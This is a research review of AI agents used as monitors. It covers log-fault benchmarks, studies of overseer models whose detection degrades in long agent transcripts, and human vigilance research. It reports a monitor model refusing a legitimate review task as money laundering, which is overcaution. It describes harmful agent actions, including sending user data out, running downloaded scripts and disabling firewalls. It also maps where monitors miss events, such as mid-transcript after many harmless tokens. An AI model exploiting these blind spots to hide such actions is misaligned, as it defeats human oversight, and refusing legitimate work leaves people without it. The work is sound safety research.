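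Detection was much easier than diagnosis. With AOI, GPT-4o-mini found the faulty component in 32.1% of localization tasks and the cause in 38.5% of diagnosis tasks. When Yang and colleagues trained part of AOI on some kinds of faults and tested it on others, its detection score rose from 65.5% to 90.9%, but its localization score fell from 22.7% to 18.2%.

These detection scores are weak evidence about false alarms. The original AIOpsLab study included only two cases without a fault, and most agents reported a fault in them. If at most two of the 32 tasks had no fault, an agent that always reported one would score at least 94%, higher than AOI's score with GPT-4o-mini.

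Another problem is that AOI's best published detection score counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. By that measure, AOI solved all 32 tasks with the open model Qwen3-14B, but its average was 66.9%. An operator who got five conflicting answers would not know which one to believe.

ITBench, another benchmark, covers site reliability (keeping online services running), security and compliance, and financial operations, according to *The Last Human Gate* (2026). Like AIOpsLab, it presents one fault episode at a time, so an agent being tested has good reason to expect a fault, unlike a monitor on an ordinary night.

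*DevOps-Gym* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether an agent can keep watch. Its 34 monitoring tasks give an agent a running program and standard commands for inspecting memory, processor use and network connections. Problems such as memory leaks become visible within 5 to 15 minutes, and some programs have no problem. The agent has to name the type of problem as well as detect it.

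The best agent, Claude Code with the older model Claude 4 Sonnet, got 20.56% of the tasks right. The instructions listed five types of fault, so an agent that guessed at random would be right on about 20% of the tasks that had a fault.

About three quarters of the failures that Tang and colleagues examined came from how the agents monitored the program. In 37% of all failures, the agent ran a command once instead of repeating it, so it could not tell whether memory use was rising. In another 26%, it answered without monitoring the program or before finishing the diagnosis. In 11%, it took readings 10 to 60 seconds apart and missed short bursts of activity. In the remaining 26%, it collected suitable data but misread it or never analysed it.

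Agents did better on the same tasks when the harness delivered the data to them. In *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents*, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B got 21 of 34 tasks right after reading the whole log. When it read the log as it arrived and could answer at any time, it got 19 right and needed only about 55% of the log on average. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is newer than the models Tang and colleagues tested, so the delivery method explains only part of the improvement.

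The model also needed an instruction to consider only resource problems and keep its reasoning short. Without it, the model spent so long on unrelated messages that it fell behind the log, and its accuracy dropped below 10%. An operator could give this instruction only if they already knew what kind of fault to expect.

In the same experiment, one version of the agent first decided whether each piece of the log was worth thinking about. This filter lowered its score from 16 correct answers to 9, and a smaller model's score from 15 to 3. A slow leak may look normal in every piece of the log, so a filter that judges each piece separately can discard all the evidence. To catch such faults, a filter would need to keep a running total or compare readings over a longer period.

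### A ninety-minute watch

No published benchmark appears to have tested a language model on a live log for many hours with only rare faults. The closest is *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which ran three online services for a nominal 90 minutes each and introduced about 60 faults per run, all in the first hour. The harness started the agent every two minutes with all the alerts so far and the agent's saved notes. The agent could also read logs and measurements, but was not told when a fault began.

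An agent got credit for detecting a fault if it reported an incident that included at least one alert caused by that fault. Each incident could count for only one fault, so an agent could not get credit for every fault by putting all the alerts into a single incident. The table shows the share of faults that some of the agents detected with two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Method | What grouped the alerts | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
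|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent | Mostly fixed rules | 77.5% | 65.6% |
| ORBIT | Fixed rules | 76.8% | 76.8% |
| RAG | Language model | 42.6% | 19.9% |
| Claude Code | Language model | 37.9% | 40.7% |
| Codex | Language model | 23.1% | 50.2% |

Runbook, which used fixed rules and no language model, detected 65.8%, more than any method in the table that relied on a language model to group alerts. Keep-agent and RAG used the same prompt and data and differed mainly in how they grouped alerts. Using rules to group them raised detection by 35 percentage points with one model and 46 with the other.

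Every agent also relied on ordinary code to detect faults first. Tian and colleagues wrote 44 alert rules, such as one that fires when more than 10% of requests fail for a minute. A fault that stayed below every threshold raised no alert, and the agents could not add their own rules. The benchmark therefore mostly tests how well an agent organises alerts, and is a weaker test of whether it would notice a strange line in a log.

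The methods took a median of 143 to 360 seconds to detect the faults they caught, depending on the method and model. Runbook took 167 seconds. A large part of these delays came from the schedule, because the harness started each agent only every two minutes.

False alarms did not lower the detection score, so a method could do well by reporting every signal as a separate incident. ORBIT worked this way, and in the busiest part of its run with Kimi K2.5 it made about 152 reports each time the harness started it. An engineer who received that many reports every two minutes would probably stop reading them.

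The results also depended heavily on which faults occurred. A simpler agent using Kimi K2.5 detected 52%, 20% and 46% of faults under three schedules on the same service. Each figure in the table averages one run on each of three services, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

Detection stayed fairly stable for most methods throughout the run, even though faults arrived four times as often by the end of the first hour. But about six faults were active at once on average, so the agents nearly always had something to find. They also could not stop watching, because the harness restarted them every two minutes regardless of what they had last concluded.

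## Overseeing other agents through long transcripts

An overseer agent usually works from a transcript, the full record of another agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. It receives instructions describing the behaviour to look for, then the transcript, and returns a verdict. A busy service's log is far too long for a model to read whole, but a transcript often fits in the context window, though the overseer may still read it poorly. In several experiments published in 2026, overseers missed many more events in long transcripts than in short ones, or could no longer tell harmful sessions from harmless ones.

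### From transcript to verdict

The simplest overseer reads each session once, after it ends. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents works this way. IT Brief Australia reports that the monitor receives the whole conversation, including the agent's private reasoning, tool calls and tool results. According to IT Brief UK, the monitor reviews each session within 30 minutes after it ends, assigns a category and a severity level, and sends suspicious cases to people.

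An overseer can give its verdict as a yes or no, a score such as 1 to 5, or a probability. Ferrao and Kumar (2026), in *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents*, get a probability without having the model write anything. Before a language model picks its next token, it computes a number, called a logit, for every token it could write. After the model has read the transcript, the software looks up the logits for the tokens "0" (harmless) and "1" (harmful), here z₀ and z₁. The probability of harm is

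s = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₀) + exp(z₁)).

Equal logits give a probability of 0.5. If z₁ is larger by 2, the probability is 0.88.

In one comparison, reading the two logits worked better than asking the model for a rating. On a measure of detection at false-alarm rates up to 20%, the small model Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.486 when it wrote a whole number from 0 to 10 and 0.698 when the two logits were used. A perfect monitor would score 1, and random guessing would score 0.1. Reading the logits is also about ten times as fast as having the model write out its reasons first. But developers can rarely do it with the strongest models. Among the leading labs, only OpenAI provides the necessary token probabilities for its current models, and only with reasoning turned off.

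To catch an event while the session is running, the overseer has to reread the growing transcript, which is expensive for the same reason that keeping a polling monitor's full history is. If each of 250 actions adds 2,000 tokens, reading the transcript after every action costs $188 at $3 per million tokens, or about $21 with prompt caching. Reading it once at the end costs $1.50. On transcripts averaging 12,430 tokens, Ferrao and Kumar found that reusing earlier computation cut the time to check every action by a factor of 3.7 for their larger monitor and 1.9 for their smaller one.

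### Why transcripts outgrew the tests

A coding agent's transcript records the files it opens, the tests it runs and the error messages it reads, so transcripts grow as agents take on longer tasks. Martin and Roger (2026) report in *Classifier Context Rot* that these transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens.

Until recently, no overseer could have read such a transcript in one go. According to Understanding AI, GPT-4 Turbo, released in November 2023, was the first model with a 128,000-token context window. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) dates the first million-token window to early 2024, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

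Tests of monitors have not kept up with the length of agent sessions. Martin and Roger note that earlier benchmarks rarely contained transcripts longer than 100,000 tokens. Ferrao and Kumar used data that excludes every transcript over 28,000 tokens. A high score on transcripts of that size is weak evidence that a monitor will do well on a session almost twenty times as long.

### Length and distraction

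Chroma tested 18 models on variants of the "needle in a haystack" task, in which the experimenter hides one sentence in a long text and asks a question that the sentence answers. Models get nearly perfect scores on the usual version, where the question and the sentence share words. When Chroma used sentences that matched the question less closely, accuracy fell faster as the text grew, even though the better models could find the same sentences in short texts. Adding a sentence that resembled the answer but was wrong also lowered accuracy, and adding four lowered it further.

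Researchers disagree about whether length alone hurts performance. An earlier experiment hid all distracting text from the model's attention without shortening the input, and performance still dropped by at least 7.9% at 30,000 tokens. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) repeated this condition and argues that the effect disappears in a control where the model can see neutral filler. It attributes most of the loss in retrieval tasks to competing statements. *AgentLongBench* (2026) also found that length alone could not explain the failures, since accuracy fell when the answer was in dense tool logs, even at the same total length.

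During a coding session, an agent may run hundreds of commands that delete files, change settings or contact other servers, nearly all of them legitimate. An overseer looking for one harmful command has to tell it apart from many similar but harmless ones, so a good score on a test of finding one sentence in a long set of essays probably overstates how well the overseer will do.

On benchmarks where models judge agents' transcripts, performance declines at much shorter lengths. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), the judges' accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens but dropped sharply beyond 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. The judges also often excused a safety violation at the end of a session if many harmless turns came before it. In *StepShield* (2026), a language model's rate of timely detection fell from 0.71 for runs of 3 to 8 steps to 0.47 for runs of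 15 to 20.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) found in *The Illusion of Robustness* that irrelevant context can flip a model's individual answers without the changes showing in its overall accuracy. An overseer with a stable average score might therefore flag different sessions depending on material unrelated to the event.

### Misses after 800,000 harmless tokens

Martin and Roger built two tests for overseers from real Claude Code sessions and from MonitorBench, an existing set of transcripts. In the first test, they added an obviously harmful command to one action in a clean session. The command either sent the user's data to an outside address or downloaded and ran a script. In the second, they added clean sessions before, or both before and after, a MonitorBench transcript in which an agent disables a firewall without good reason. Disabling the firewall is subtler than the harmful commands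 because a coding agent may have legitimate reasons to change a firewall.

Martin and Roger tested Anthropic's Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at several reasoning levels. The prompt resembled one that Anthropic uses to review sessions after they end. It contained a list of harm categories and an instruction to begin the answer with "true" or "false". They adjusted the wording for each model until the model flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts.

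When 800,000 tokens of harmless activity came before the subtle event, the models missed it 2 to 30 times as often as in the original transcripts. A twofold increase could be a rise from 2% to 4% or from 40% to 80%, depending on the model's original miss rate. The model with the thirtyfold increase must have done very well on the original, shorter transcripts, missing at most 3.3% of events, because a miss rate can't exceed 100%.

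All three models also missed more of the obvious commands in the middle of a long transcript, and none caught them all. Models could identify these commands when the transcript stopped immediately afterward, so the failures do not come from an inability to recognise the commands as harmful.

Detection was worst when the event was in the middle of the transcript, especially for models that did not reason before answering. One model without extended reasoning detected only 5% of subtle events when 500,000 harmless tokens came before the event and 100,000 came after it. Flagging 2% of transcripts at random would catch 2%. Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning also got worse, but by much less.

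Chroma, in contrast, found no notable effect of position when it placed its hidden sentence at 11 points in the text. Its question named the sentence's topic, whereas an overseer has to search for several kinds of harm that may not be present. This may explain the difference, but neither study tested that explanation.

Because Martin and Roger did not measure false-alarm rates precisely, their comparisons between models are less reliable than those between short and long transcripts for the same model. They also joined unrelated sessions, while in ordinary use the event and the harmless activity belong to the same project. Each harmful event took up a short stretch of the transcript. Events spread over a whole session might be even harder to detect, since the overseer would have to connect distant passages. Newer models have since replaced all three that were tested, and may do better.

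### What the remedies did

More reasoning usually helped, with two exceptions in Martin and Roger's tests. Opus 4.6 did not use a larger reasoning budget when given one, and GPT-5.4 did not benefit from a larger budget when harmless activity came before the subtle event. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) also found that reasoning helped in the longest quarter of its transcripts. A Gemini model without reasoning got much worse at judging an agent's steps in these transcripts, while the version with reasoning stayed fairly stable.

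Checking at several points also helped. Martin and Roger cut the transcript after an action, had the monitor read everything up to that point, and repeated this at later points. With more frequent checks, the monitor was more likely to read the transcript while the harmful action was still near the end. Each check covers a different text, unlike rereading an unchanged web page, which rarely gives a monitor new information.

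The extra checks add false alarms as well as cost. If each check has a 2% false-alarm rate, 20 independent checks would flag about a third of harmless sessions, though checks that share most of their text would probably flag fewer. An operator should measure the false-alarm rate for whole sessions rather than for single checks.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found that monitors missed 42.2% of errors in a model's chain of reasoning when they judged each step as it came, compared with 38.3% when they read the finished argument once. A conclusion can reveal that an earlier step was wrong, and a monitor that has not reached it lacks that clue, although the study did not isolate the effect of withholding the conclusion. Early checks are better suited to events that an overseer can recognise as soon as they appear, such as a command that sends a user's data to a stranger.

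An overseer could instead read only the most recent steps. In StepShield, the rate of timely detection was 0.52 when the model read just the current step, 0.59 when it also read the previous five, and 0.55 when it read them all. The differences are small, and the runs had at most 20 steps. An overseer that read only the last five steps also could not tell that a payment broke a limit the user had set an hour earlier.

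Martin and Roger also inserted a reminder to look for harmful actions after every tool call. This helped the monitors catch obvious commands but not subtle events with 300,000 harmless tokens on each side, possibly because reminders tell the model what to look for but do not help it decide whether disabling a firewall was justified. Still, a 30-token reminder after each of 250 actions would add only 7,500 tokens, or 1.5%, to a 500,000-token transcript.

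Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of one task, gave the weakest results. Martin and Roger fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, on texts of up to 65,000 tokens. Training on real transcripts with artificial one-line attacks greatly improved detection of very similar commands, but its effect on subtle events was too small to rule out chance. Training instead on generated records, such as a log of company spending with rules about who needed approval, helped slightly with the obvious commands but made the model worse at detecting subtle events. Adding more varied logs did not help.

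Training on the first set improved the model's reading of long transcripts, but the improvement did not carry over to a different kind of event. Operators rarely have training examples of every event that matters.

### False suspicion at 50,000 tokens

Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, found a different failure in much shorter transcripts. They used a task in which an agent reads a user's emails, works out how much money she owes her friends, and pays them. They lengthened the transcripts from 20,000–30,000 tokens to more than 50,000, mainly by adding searches through emails and files. They then inserted one of four kinds of violation at the beginning, middle or end, and compared each harmful transcript with a matching harmless one.

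Seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.5, rated how suspicious each transcript was, from 1 to 5. Yang and colleagues measured what they call the suspicion gap, the mean score of the harmful transcripts minus the mean score of the harmless ones. A gap of 0 means the monitor rated both groups equally suspicious on average.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 distinguished harmful from harmless transcripts reasonably well when they were short, but the gap between their scores shrank almost to zero beyond 50,000 tokens. Past 30,000 tokens, harmless transcripts sometimes received higher scores than harmful ones. Yang and colleagues call this paranoia and suggest that models become suspicious when they lose track of what has happened.

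Length explains only some of the poor results. The gap collapsed as transcripts got longer for two kinds of violation, a payment to an address with one wrong letter and a series of small payments that together broke a limit. For the other two, payments to the wrong person for a named role and payments from a budget the user had excluded, the monitor separated the groups poorly at every length. The prompt may have contributed, because it included an instruction to check that the agent had followed instructions but also the statement that "Actions without explicit authorizations are not suspicious."

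Another difficulty is that padding changed both what the agent did and how much it did. The table compares the padded transcripts with the originals. A tool difference of 0 means the agent used each tool equally often in both.

| Violation | Tool difference, under 10,000 tokens | Tool difference, over 50,000 tokens | Share of padding, over 50,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address with one wrong letter | 0.28 | 1.12 | 58% |
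| Wrong person for a named role | 0.19 | 1.02 | 53% |
| Small payments that break a limit | 0.18 | 0.12 | 6% |
| Excluded budget | 0.21 | 1.03 | 53% |

In three of the four cases, the longest transcripts contained far more searching relative to paying. A monitor might rate these transcripts higher because so much searching looks odd for an agent that only had to pay a few friends. In the fourth case, the small payments, the mix of tools hardly changed but the gap still collapsed, so the padding's content cannot be the whole explanation.

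Some monitors returned no verdict. When Haiku 4.5 had to judge the small payments, it refused in every transcript of up to 40,000 tokens and in 87% of those over 50,000. According to Yang and colleagues, models often mistook the task for a request to help launder money. A refusal, like an invalid answer about a log, amounts to a miss unless the harness reports it.

### Separating facts from judgment

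Yang and colleagues' remedy, ledger-based monitoring, splits the work between two model calls:

1. The first call reads the whole transcript and lists the relevant facts in a ledger, such as whom the user asked the agent to pay and whom it paid. Its prompt is neutral and does not ask whether anything is wrong.
2. The second call reads only the ledger, compares the facts with safety rules, and gives a score from 1 to 5.

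With a ledger, Sonnet 4.5's gap stayed above 1.5 for most kinds of violation, even beyond 50,000 tokens. The neutral wording also prevented the refusals, but it sometimes made the small payments look so ordinary that the second call gave them a low score. The ledger made all seven models better at noticing payments from the excluded budget, but Haiku 3.5, the oldest small model, gained little on the harder violations. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) similarly reports that summarising transcripts in stages improved monitoring and that stronger models gained more.

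The comparison favours the ledger monitor, however. Yang and colleagues wrote it a separate extraction prompt for each kind of violation, while the ordinary monitor had only a general instruction to find concerning behaviour. Part of the improvement may come from this extra information about what to look for rather than from splitting the work.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows how much an instruction can matter. A 14-billion-parameter model judged transcripts from a simulated support desk. When told to check each step, it flagged every fault of four types and none of 100 clean runs. The sessions were short and scripted, but the result suggests a fairer test of the ledger, in which the ordinary monitor would get the same specific instructions in a single prompt.

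An operator covering all four violations would also need four ledgers, which means either reading the transcript four times or writing one broader prompt that might work less well. The second call cannot recover a fact that the first one left out.

### Comparing two sessions

In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) studies events that no overseer could detect from a single transcript. For example, a customer of a shared AI service asks for the delivery address on file, and the assistant gives one. The overseer has to decide whether that address belongs to the customer or has leaked from another customer's data.

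Xu drew two possible values at random for each request and flipped a coin to decide which belonged to the user. The transcript therefore looks the same whether or not there was a leak. In general, a monitor's balanced accuracy, the average of its hit rate and the share of harmless cases it passes, cannot exceed

1/2 + TV/2.

The total variation distance (TV) is 0 if harmful and harmless sessions produce identical transcripts and 1 if their transcripts never overlap. Here it is 0, so no monitor can do better than 50%.

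A second run provides the missing information. The operator changes the other customer's data and repeats the request. If the stated address changes too, the first answer depended on that data. Xu gave seven models both runs and told them to block the session if the values differed. Their balanced accuracy averaged 90.0%, compared with 65.8% when they had both runs but not the rule.

This is a useful test of length because the overseer only has to find one value in each run and compare the two. Xu placed the value in the middle of sessions padded with unrelated tool calls and results, and varied their length from 2 to 64 turns. With a single run, balanced accuracy stayed between 49.6% and 50.3%, as the formula requires. With both runs and the rule, two of the seven models, Mistral Small 24B and Qwen 2.5 72B, fell from nearly perfect on short sessions to close to chance on long ones, losing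 up to 39 percentage points.

The other five models held steady or improved by up to 9 points. The average across all seven declined smoothly, although no individual model did. Scores on short sessions did not predict which models would fail, so an operator would have to test each model on sessions as long as those it will monitor.

Xu tested older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, on artificial sessions. The five that held up might still fail at the lengths Martin and Roger used. Comparing two known values is also much easier than searching a session for any kind of harm.

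### More misses or more false alarms

Martin and Roger found that long transcripts cause more misses, while Yang and colleagues found more suspicion of harmless sessions. The same loss of sensitivity (d′) can produce both results, because the monitor's threshold for flagging a session (its criterion) determines which kind of error it makes more often.

A monitor that catches 97% of harmful sessions and flags 2% of harmless ones has a d′ of 3.9. Suppose its d′ falls to 1.5 in long transcripts. It will then miss 71% of harmful sessions if its false-alarm rate stays at 2%, or flag 65% of harmless ones if its hit rate stays at 97%.

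Martin and Roger asked for a yes or no and tuned their prompts to keep false alarms rare, so if a monitor became worse at telling harmful transcripts from harmless ones, the decline would appear mainly as misses. Yang and colleagues asked for a score and set no threshold, so the scores of harmless transcripts could rise. In Xu's single-run test, models had no basis for telling leaks from harmless sessions, and their decisions differed widely. Llama 3.1 8B approved 98% of the leaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the harmless sessions.

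The criterion may have shifted in Martin and Roger's tests too. They did not report exact false-alarm rates at each length, so a shift can't be ruled out, but it could hardly explain the worst result alone. If the model that detected 5% of events had caught 80% in the original transcripts, with a false-alarm rate of 2%, that rate would have had to fall to about one in 360,000 for its sensitivity to stay the same. It is much more likely that the model became worse at separating harmful transcripts from harmless ones.

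The suspicion gap does not show which way a monitor's criterion has moved, since the gap is zero whether all transcripts score 1 or all score 5. Evaluators therefore need to report results for harmful and harmless transcripts separately at each length. In Mohammadi, for example, a judge that saw only the user's request and the agent's final reply appeared to detect four kinds of fault at rates between 34% and 76%, but it flagged the fault-free versions equally often. It could not have detected the faults, because none of them changed the reply.

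Running such a test on long transcripts would not cost much. If a monitor raised no false alarms on 150 harmless transcripts, its false-alarm rate would be below about 2% at 95% confidence. At 800,000 tokens per transcript and $3 per million tokens, reading all 150 would cost $360. Showing that the rate was below 0.1% would take 3,000 transcripts, also with no false alarms, and cost $7,200. It would be much harder to find 3,000 different sessions of that length and confirm that nothing harmful happened in any of them.

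## What research on human vigilance found

Overseer agents miss more events in long transcripts than in short ones. People who keep watch also miss more events as time passes, even when the task is simple and they have almost nothing to remember. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. They have measured it for about 75 years but still disagree about what causes it and how much it matters outside the laboratory.

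### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British radar operators on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched their screens for the small blips that marked German submarines. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the operators were well trained and motivated but missed more blips as the watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

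In an experiment reported in 1948, Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a simple clock. A six-inch pointer moved around a plain white surface, one step every second. Occasionally it jumped two steps at once, and the observer had to report the double jump.

Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, gives the rate as 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* puts it at about 12 per half-hour. Both would be right if each half-hour contained 12 double jumps in 20 minutes followed by a ten-minute gap. At 12 per half-hour, about one step in 150 was a double jump. Some online summaries say 12 every 30 seconds, but then two fifths of all steps would have been double jumps, too many for a rare event.

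Detection fell by about 10% after the first half-hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour watch. With 12 double jumps per half-hour, a 10% fall means each observer missed roughly one more per half-hour.

Mackworth also tried several changes to the watch. Observers who took a half-hour break after the first half-hour recovered fully. Others had to listen for a telephone call while they watched and performed worse overall, but their detection rose sharply when the call came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. A third group watched a second display, on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth had told them to expect more signals then, but the warning had no effect.

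Klein and Feltmate (2025) conclude in *The vigilance decrement* that interrupting observers helped and urging them to pay attention did not. But the telephone call both interrupted the observers and urged them to pay attention, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the message rather than the interruption.

At least one person scored well on the clock test without watching the clock as intended. The psychologist Brian Shackel kept a high score night after night in a 1952 experiment on sleep loss. He later explained that he had paced the room counting the clicks and compared his count with the pointer's position. Observers had 15 seconds to report a double jump, so he usually noticed in time.

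Later studies confirmed that most of the decline comes early. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies of simple visual signals. For stationary signals, such as a spot of light, the loss was small and nearly all of it occurred within about 35 minutes. The loss was larger for moving signals, such as Mackworth's pointer, and Teichner attributed this to tired eyes. Other reviews found that at least half of the loss occurs within 15 minutes, and in very demanding tasks it can begin within the first few minutes.

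Teichner also called the decline "more presumed than established". Before the watch began, experimenters rarely measured how well people could detect the signal, and they gave them little practice. They often averaged results over 10 to 30 minutes, which hides the period of fastest change. The smooth curve in textbooks is also an average, and Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that individual observers rarely follow it.

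### Lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion or lapses

Observers may detect fewer events because they have become worse at telling events from non-events, because they want more evidence before they respond, or because they sometimes stop paying attention. Suppose an observer's false-alarm rate starts at 5%, and their hit rate falls from 85% in the first half-hour to 75% in the second. The table shows how each cause alone would change the other measures.

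| Period and cause | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity, d′ | Criterion, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half-hour | 85% | 5% | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Second, lower sensitivity | 75% | 10% | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Second, stricter criterion | 75% | 2.2% | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Second, inattentive 12% of the time | 75% | 4.4% | 2.4 | 0.5 |

In the last row, the observer performs as well as before whenever they are paying attention. But an experimenter using the standard formulas would conclude that the observer had become less sensitive and more cautious.

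The false-alarm rate could separate these causes, but most observers raise very few false alarms. On Mackworth's clock, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would mean about four false alarms an hour. If a stricter criterion then lowered the hit rate from 85% to 75%, false alarms would fall to about one an hour. An experimenter could not measure that change reliably in a single observer. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) makes the same complaint about many of the tasks still in use.

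The first studies to separate sensitivity from criterion had conflicting results. In 1963, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that observers became more cautious without losing sensitivity. The same year, Jane Mackworth and a colleague found that sensitivity fell when people watched a moving clock hand to detect brief pauses. People in the second study had to respond much more often, which suggested that the pace of the task mattered.

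In 1979, Raja Parasuraman tested listeners with sounds that came 15 or 30 times a minute. Some had to detect a tone hidden in a burst of noise, so each sound contained all the information they needed. Others heard only tones and had to remember the usual loudness to notice when one was slightly louder. Over 45 minutes, hits and false alarms both fell in all four conditions, as they would if listeners became more cautious. Sensitivity fell only when listeners had to remember the usual loudness and the sounds came at the faster rate.

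See and colleagues (1995) then combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies. They measured the loss of sensitivity as the drop from the first period of the watch to the last, divided by a measure of the random variation in scores. The average loss was 0.71. The table shows the averages for different kinds of task, with the number of conditions in brackets. Physical signals are changes in brightness, loudness or size, while symbols are letters or digits.

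| What the observer judged | Slow events | Fast events |
|---|---|---|
| Physical signal, nothing to remember | 0.91 (7) | 0.74 (30) |
| Symbol, nothing to remember | 0.00 (1) | 0.47 (30) |
| Physical signal against a remembered standard | 0.38 (15) | 0.72 (45) |
| Symbol against a remembered standard | 0.78 (3) | 0.76 (5) |

The third row fits Parasuraman's result, since the loss was almost twice as large when events came quickly. The first row does not fit it, because sensitivity also fell in slow tasks with nothing to remember, though that figure comes from only seven conditions. See and colleagues concluded that sensitivity declines in many more situations than researchers had thought.

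Stronger signals are easier to detect and make performance steadier over time. Lengthening a signal also helps, up to about four seconds. In one experiment with sounds, making every sound louder halfway through the watch raised detection for the rest of it. A brighter blip or louder alarm can therefore offset some of the decline, whatever its cause.

In 2016, Thomson and colleagues challenged the evidence for a loss of sensitivity. If an observer already raises almost no false alarms, a stricter criterion can lower only the hit rate, so the formulas show a loss of sensitivity that has not happened. To get more false alarms, Thomson and colleagues asked people to watch a stream of words for four-legged animals and included some animals without four legs as decoys. Comparing responses to targets and decoys showed that people had become more cautious but no less sensitive. Critics replied that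 Thomson and colleagues had ignored large parts of the earlier research, and Klein and Feltmate agree.

McCarley and Yamani avoided the problem by varying the strength of the signal and plotting how often people responded at each strength. The three causes change this curve in different ways:

- If sensitivity falls, the curve becomes less steep.
- If the criterion becomes stricter, people need a stronger signal before they respond, so the whole curve shifts.
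- If attention lapses, people miss even the most obvious signals some of the time, so the top of the curve drops.

McCarley and Yamani found all three changes. But when other researchers applied the method to a large earlier study, the apparent loss of sensitivity turned out to be lapses. Hemmerich and colleagues report that later work of this kind has found only two reliable causes of the decrement, lapses and a stricter criterion. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) used a different task and reached a similar conclusion about sensitivity in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*.

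The newer evidence therefore favours caution and lapses as the usual causes. A real loss of sensitivity is still most plausible when events come quickly, signals are weak and the observer has to remember a standard. To find out how common this loss is, researchers would need to repeat See and colleagues' comparison with methods that can detect lapses.

### Why detection declines

Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) argue that keeping watch is hard work and uses up limited mental resources faster than the observer can restore them. This contradicts the older view that watching is easy and that people fail because it doesn't stimulate them enough.

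There is good evidence that watching is hard. Grier (2003) notes that people give vigilance tasks high scores on NASA's standard questionnaire about mental workload, generally higher than for mental arithmetic or grammatical reasoning. In a three-hour experiment from 1971, stress hormones rose both in people who watched for changes in a light and in people who did a busy task with buttons, levers and pedals. In another study, reported fatigue more than doubled during a 40-minute watch. Several experiments found a steeper decline in more demanding tasks, as this explanation predicts.

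A second view is that observers disengage because the task gives them too little to do, and their minds wander. They may find the task tiring because they keep forcing their attention back to something dull, so effort and fatigue do not show that a mental resource has run out. This view is supported by evidence that people report more unrelated thoughts as a watch goes on and often do better when the task is more varied or engaging. Some experiments with 6 to 36 sources to watch found little or no decline over several hours, although people missed many signals throughout.

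But more work does not always help. Mackworth's observers did worse while listening for the telephone, and other researchers found that extra demands helped only when they were small. One recent experiment found a marked decline with both light and heavy workloads but none with a moderate one. A later experiment did not reproduce this pattern.

According to a third group of explanations, people keep the same mental capacity throughout but devote less of it to the task. They may lose control over where their attention goes, or unconsciously come to feel that it would be better used elsewhere. This would explain why a telephone call could restore detection so quickly, which would be surprising if observers had exhausted their resources. Rewards also improve performance, but only briefly. The evidence that control weakens is mixed. One study found no decline in people's control of attention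 during the task, while another found that declining control correlated only weakly with the fall in detection.

Falling alertness is probably not the whole explanation either. Resting pupil size roughly indicates how alert someone is. *Pupillometry and the vigilance decrement*, by Martin, Whittaker and Johnston, found that the pupil's brief response to the task tracked the decline in detection, but its resting size did not.

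Part of the decline may come from people correcting their expectations. Experimenters usually let people practise with signals that come much more often than in the real test, so people begin the watch expecting too many. As they learn how rare the signals are, they report fewer. An analysis of 30 studies supported this explanation, finding that people at first responded more often than there were signals, and that the two numbers then moved closer together. An observer who wants to make as few errors as possible should adopt a stricter criterion when signals are rarer. However, this can't explain lapses or why a break restores detection.

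Klein and Feltmate doubt that researchers will find a single cause of declining vigilance, and the evidence supports them. Learning the true signal rate can explain why observers grow more cautious, and mind-wandering can explain lapses. Depleted mental resources remain the best explanation when sensitivity really falls.

### Why people miss rare targets

People can miss an event because it is rare, regardless of how long they have been watching. In visual search, a person examines an image, such as an X-ray of a suitcase, and decides whether it contains a target. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that people miss a larger share of targets when few images contain one, which is called the low-prevalence effect.

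Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which mammographers looked for the same cancers under two conditions. They missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% when a much larger share of the cases had cancer. Since the cancers were the same, the difference can't be due to some being harder to see.

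The effect may be larger for the rarest targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rare and common items were different objects, so some of the gap may reflect how easy each was to recognise.

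The rarity of one kind of target could matter even when targets as a whole are not so rare. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, point out that about 0.5% of mammograms show cancer, but one sign of it appears in fewer than 0.05%. A radiologist who is good at finding cancer in general may still miss that sign.

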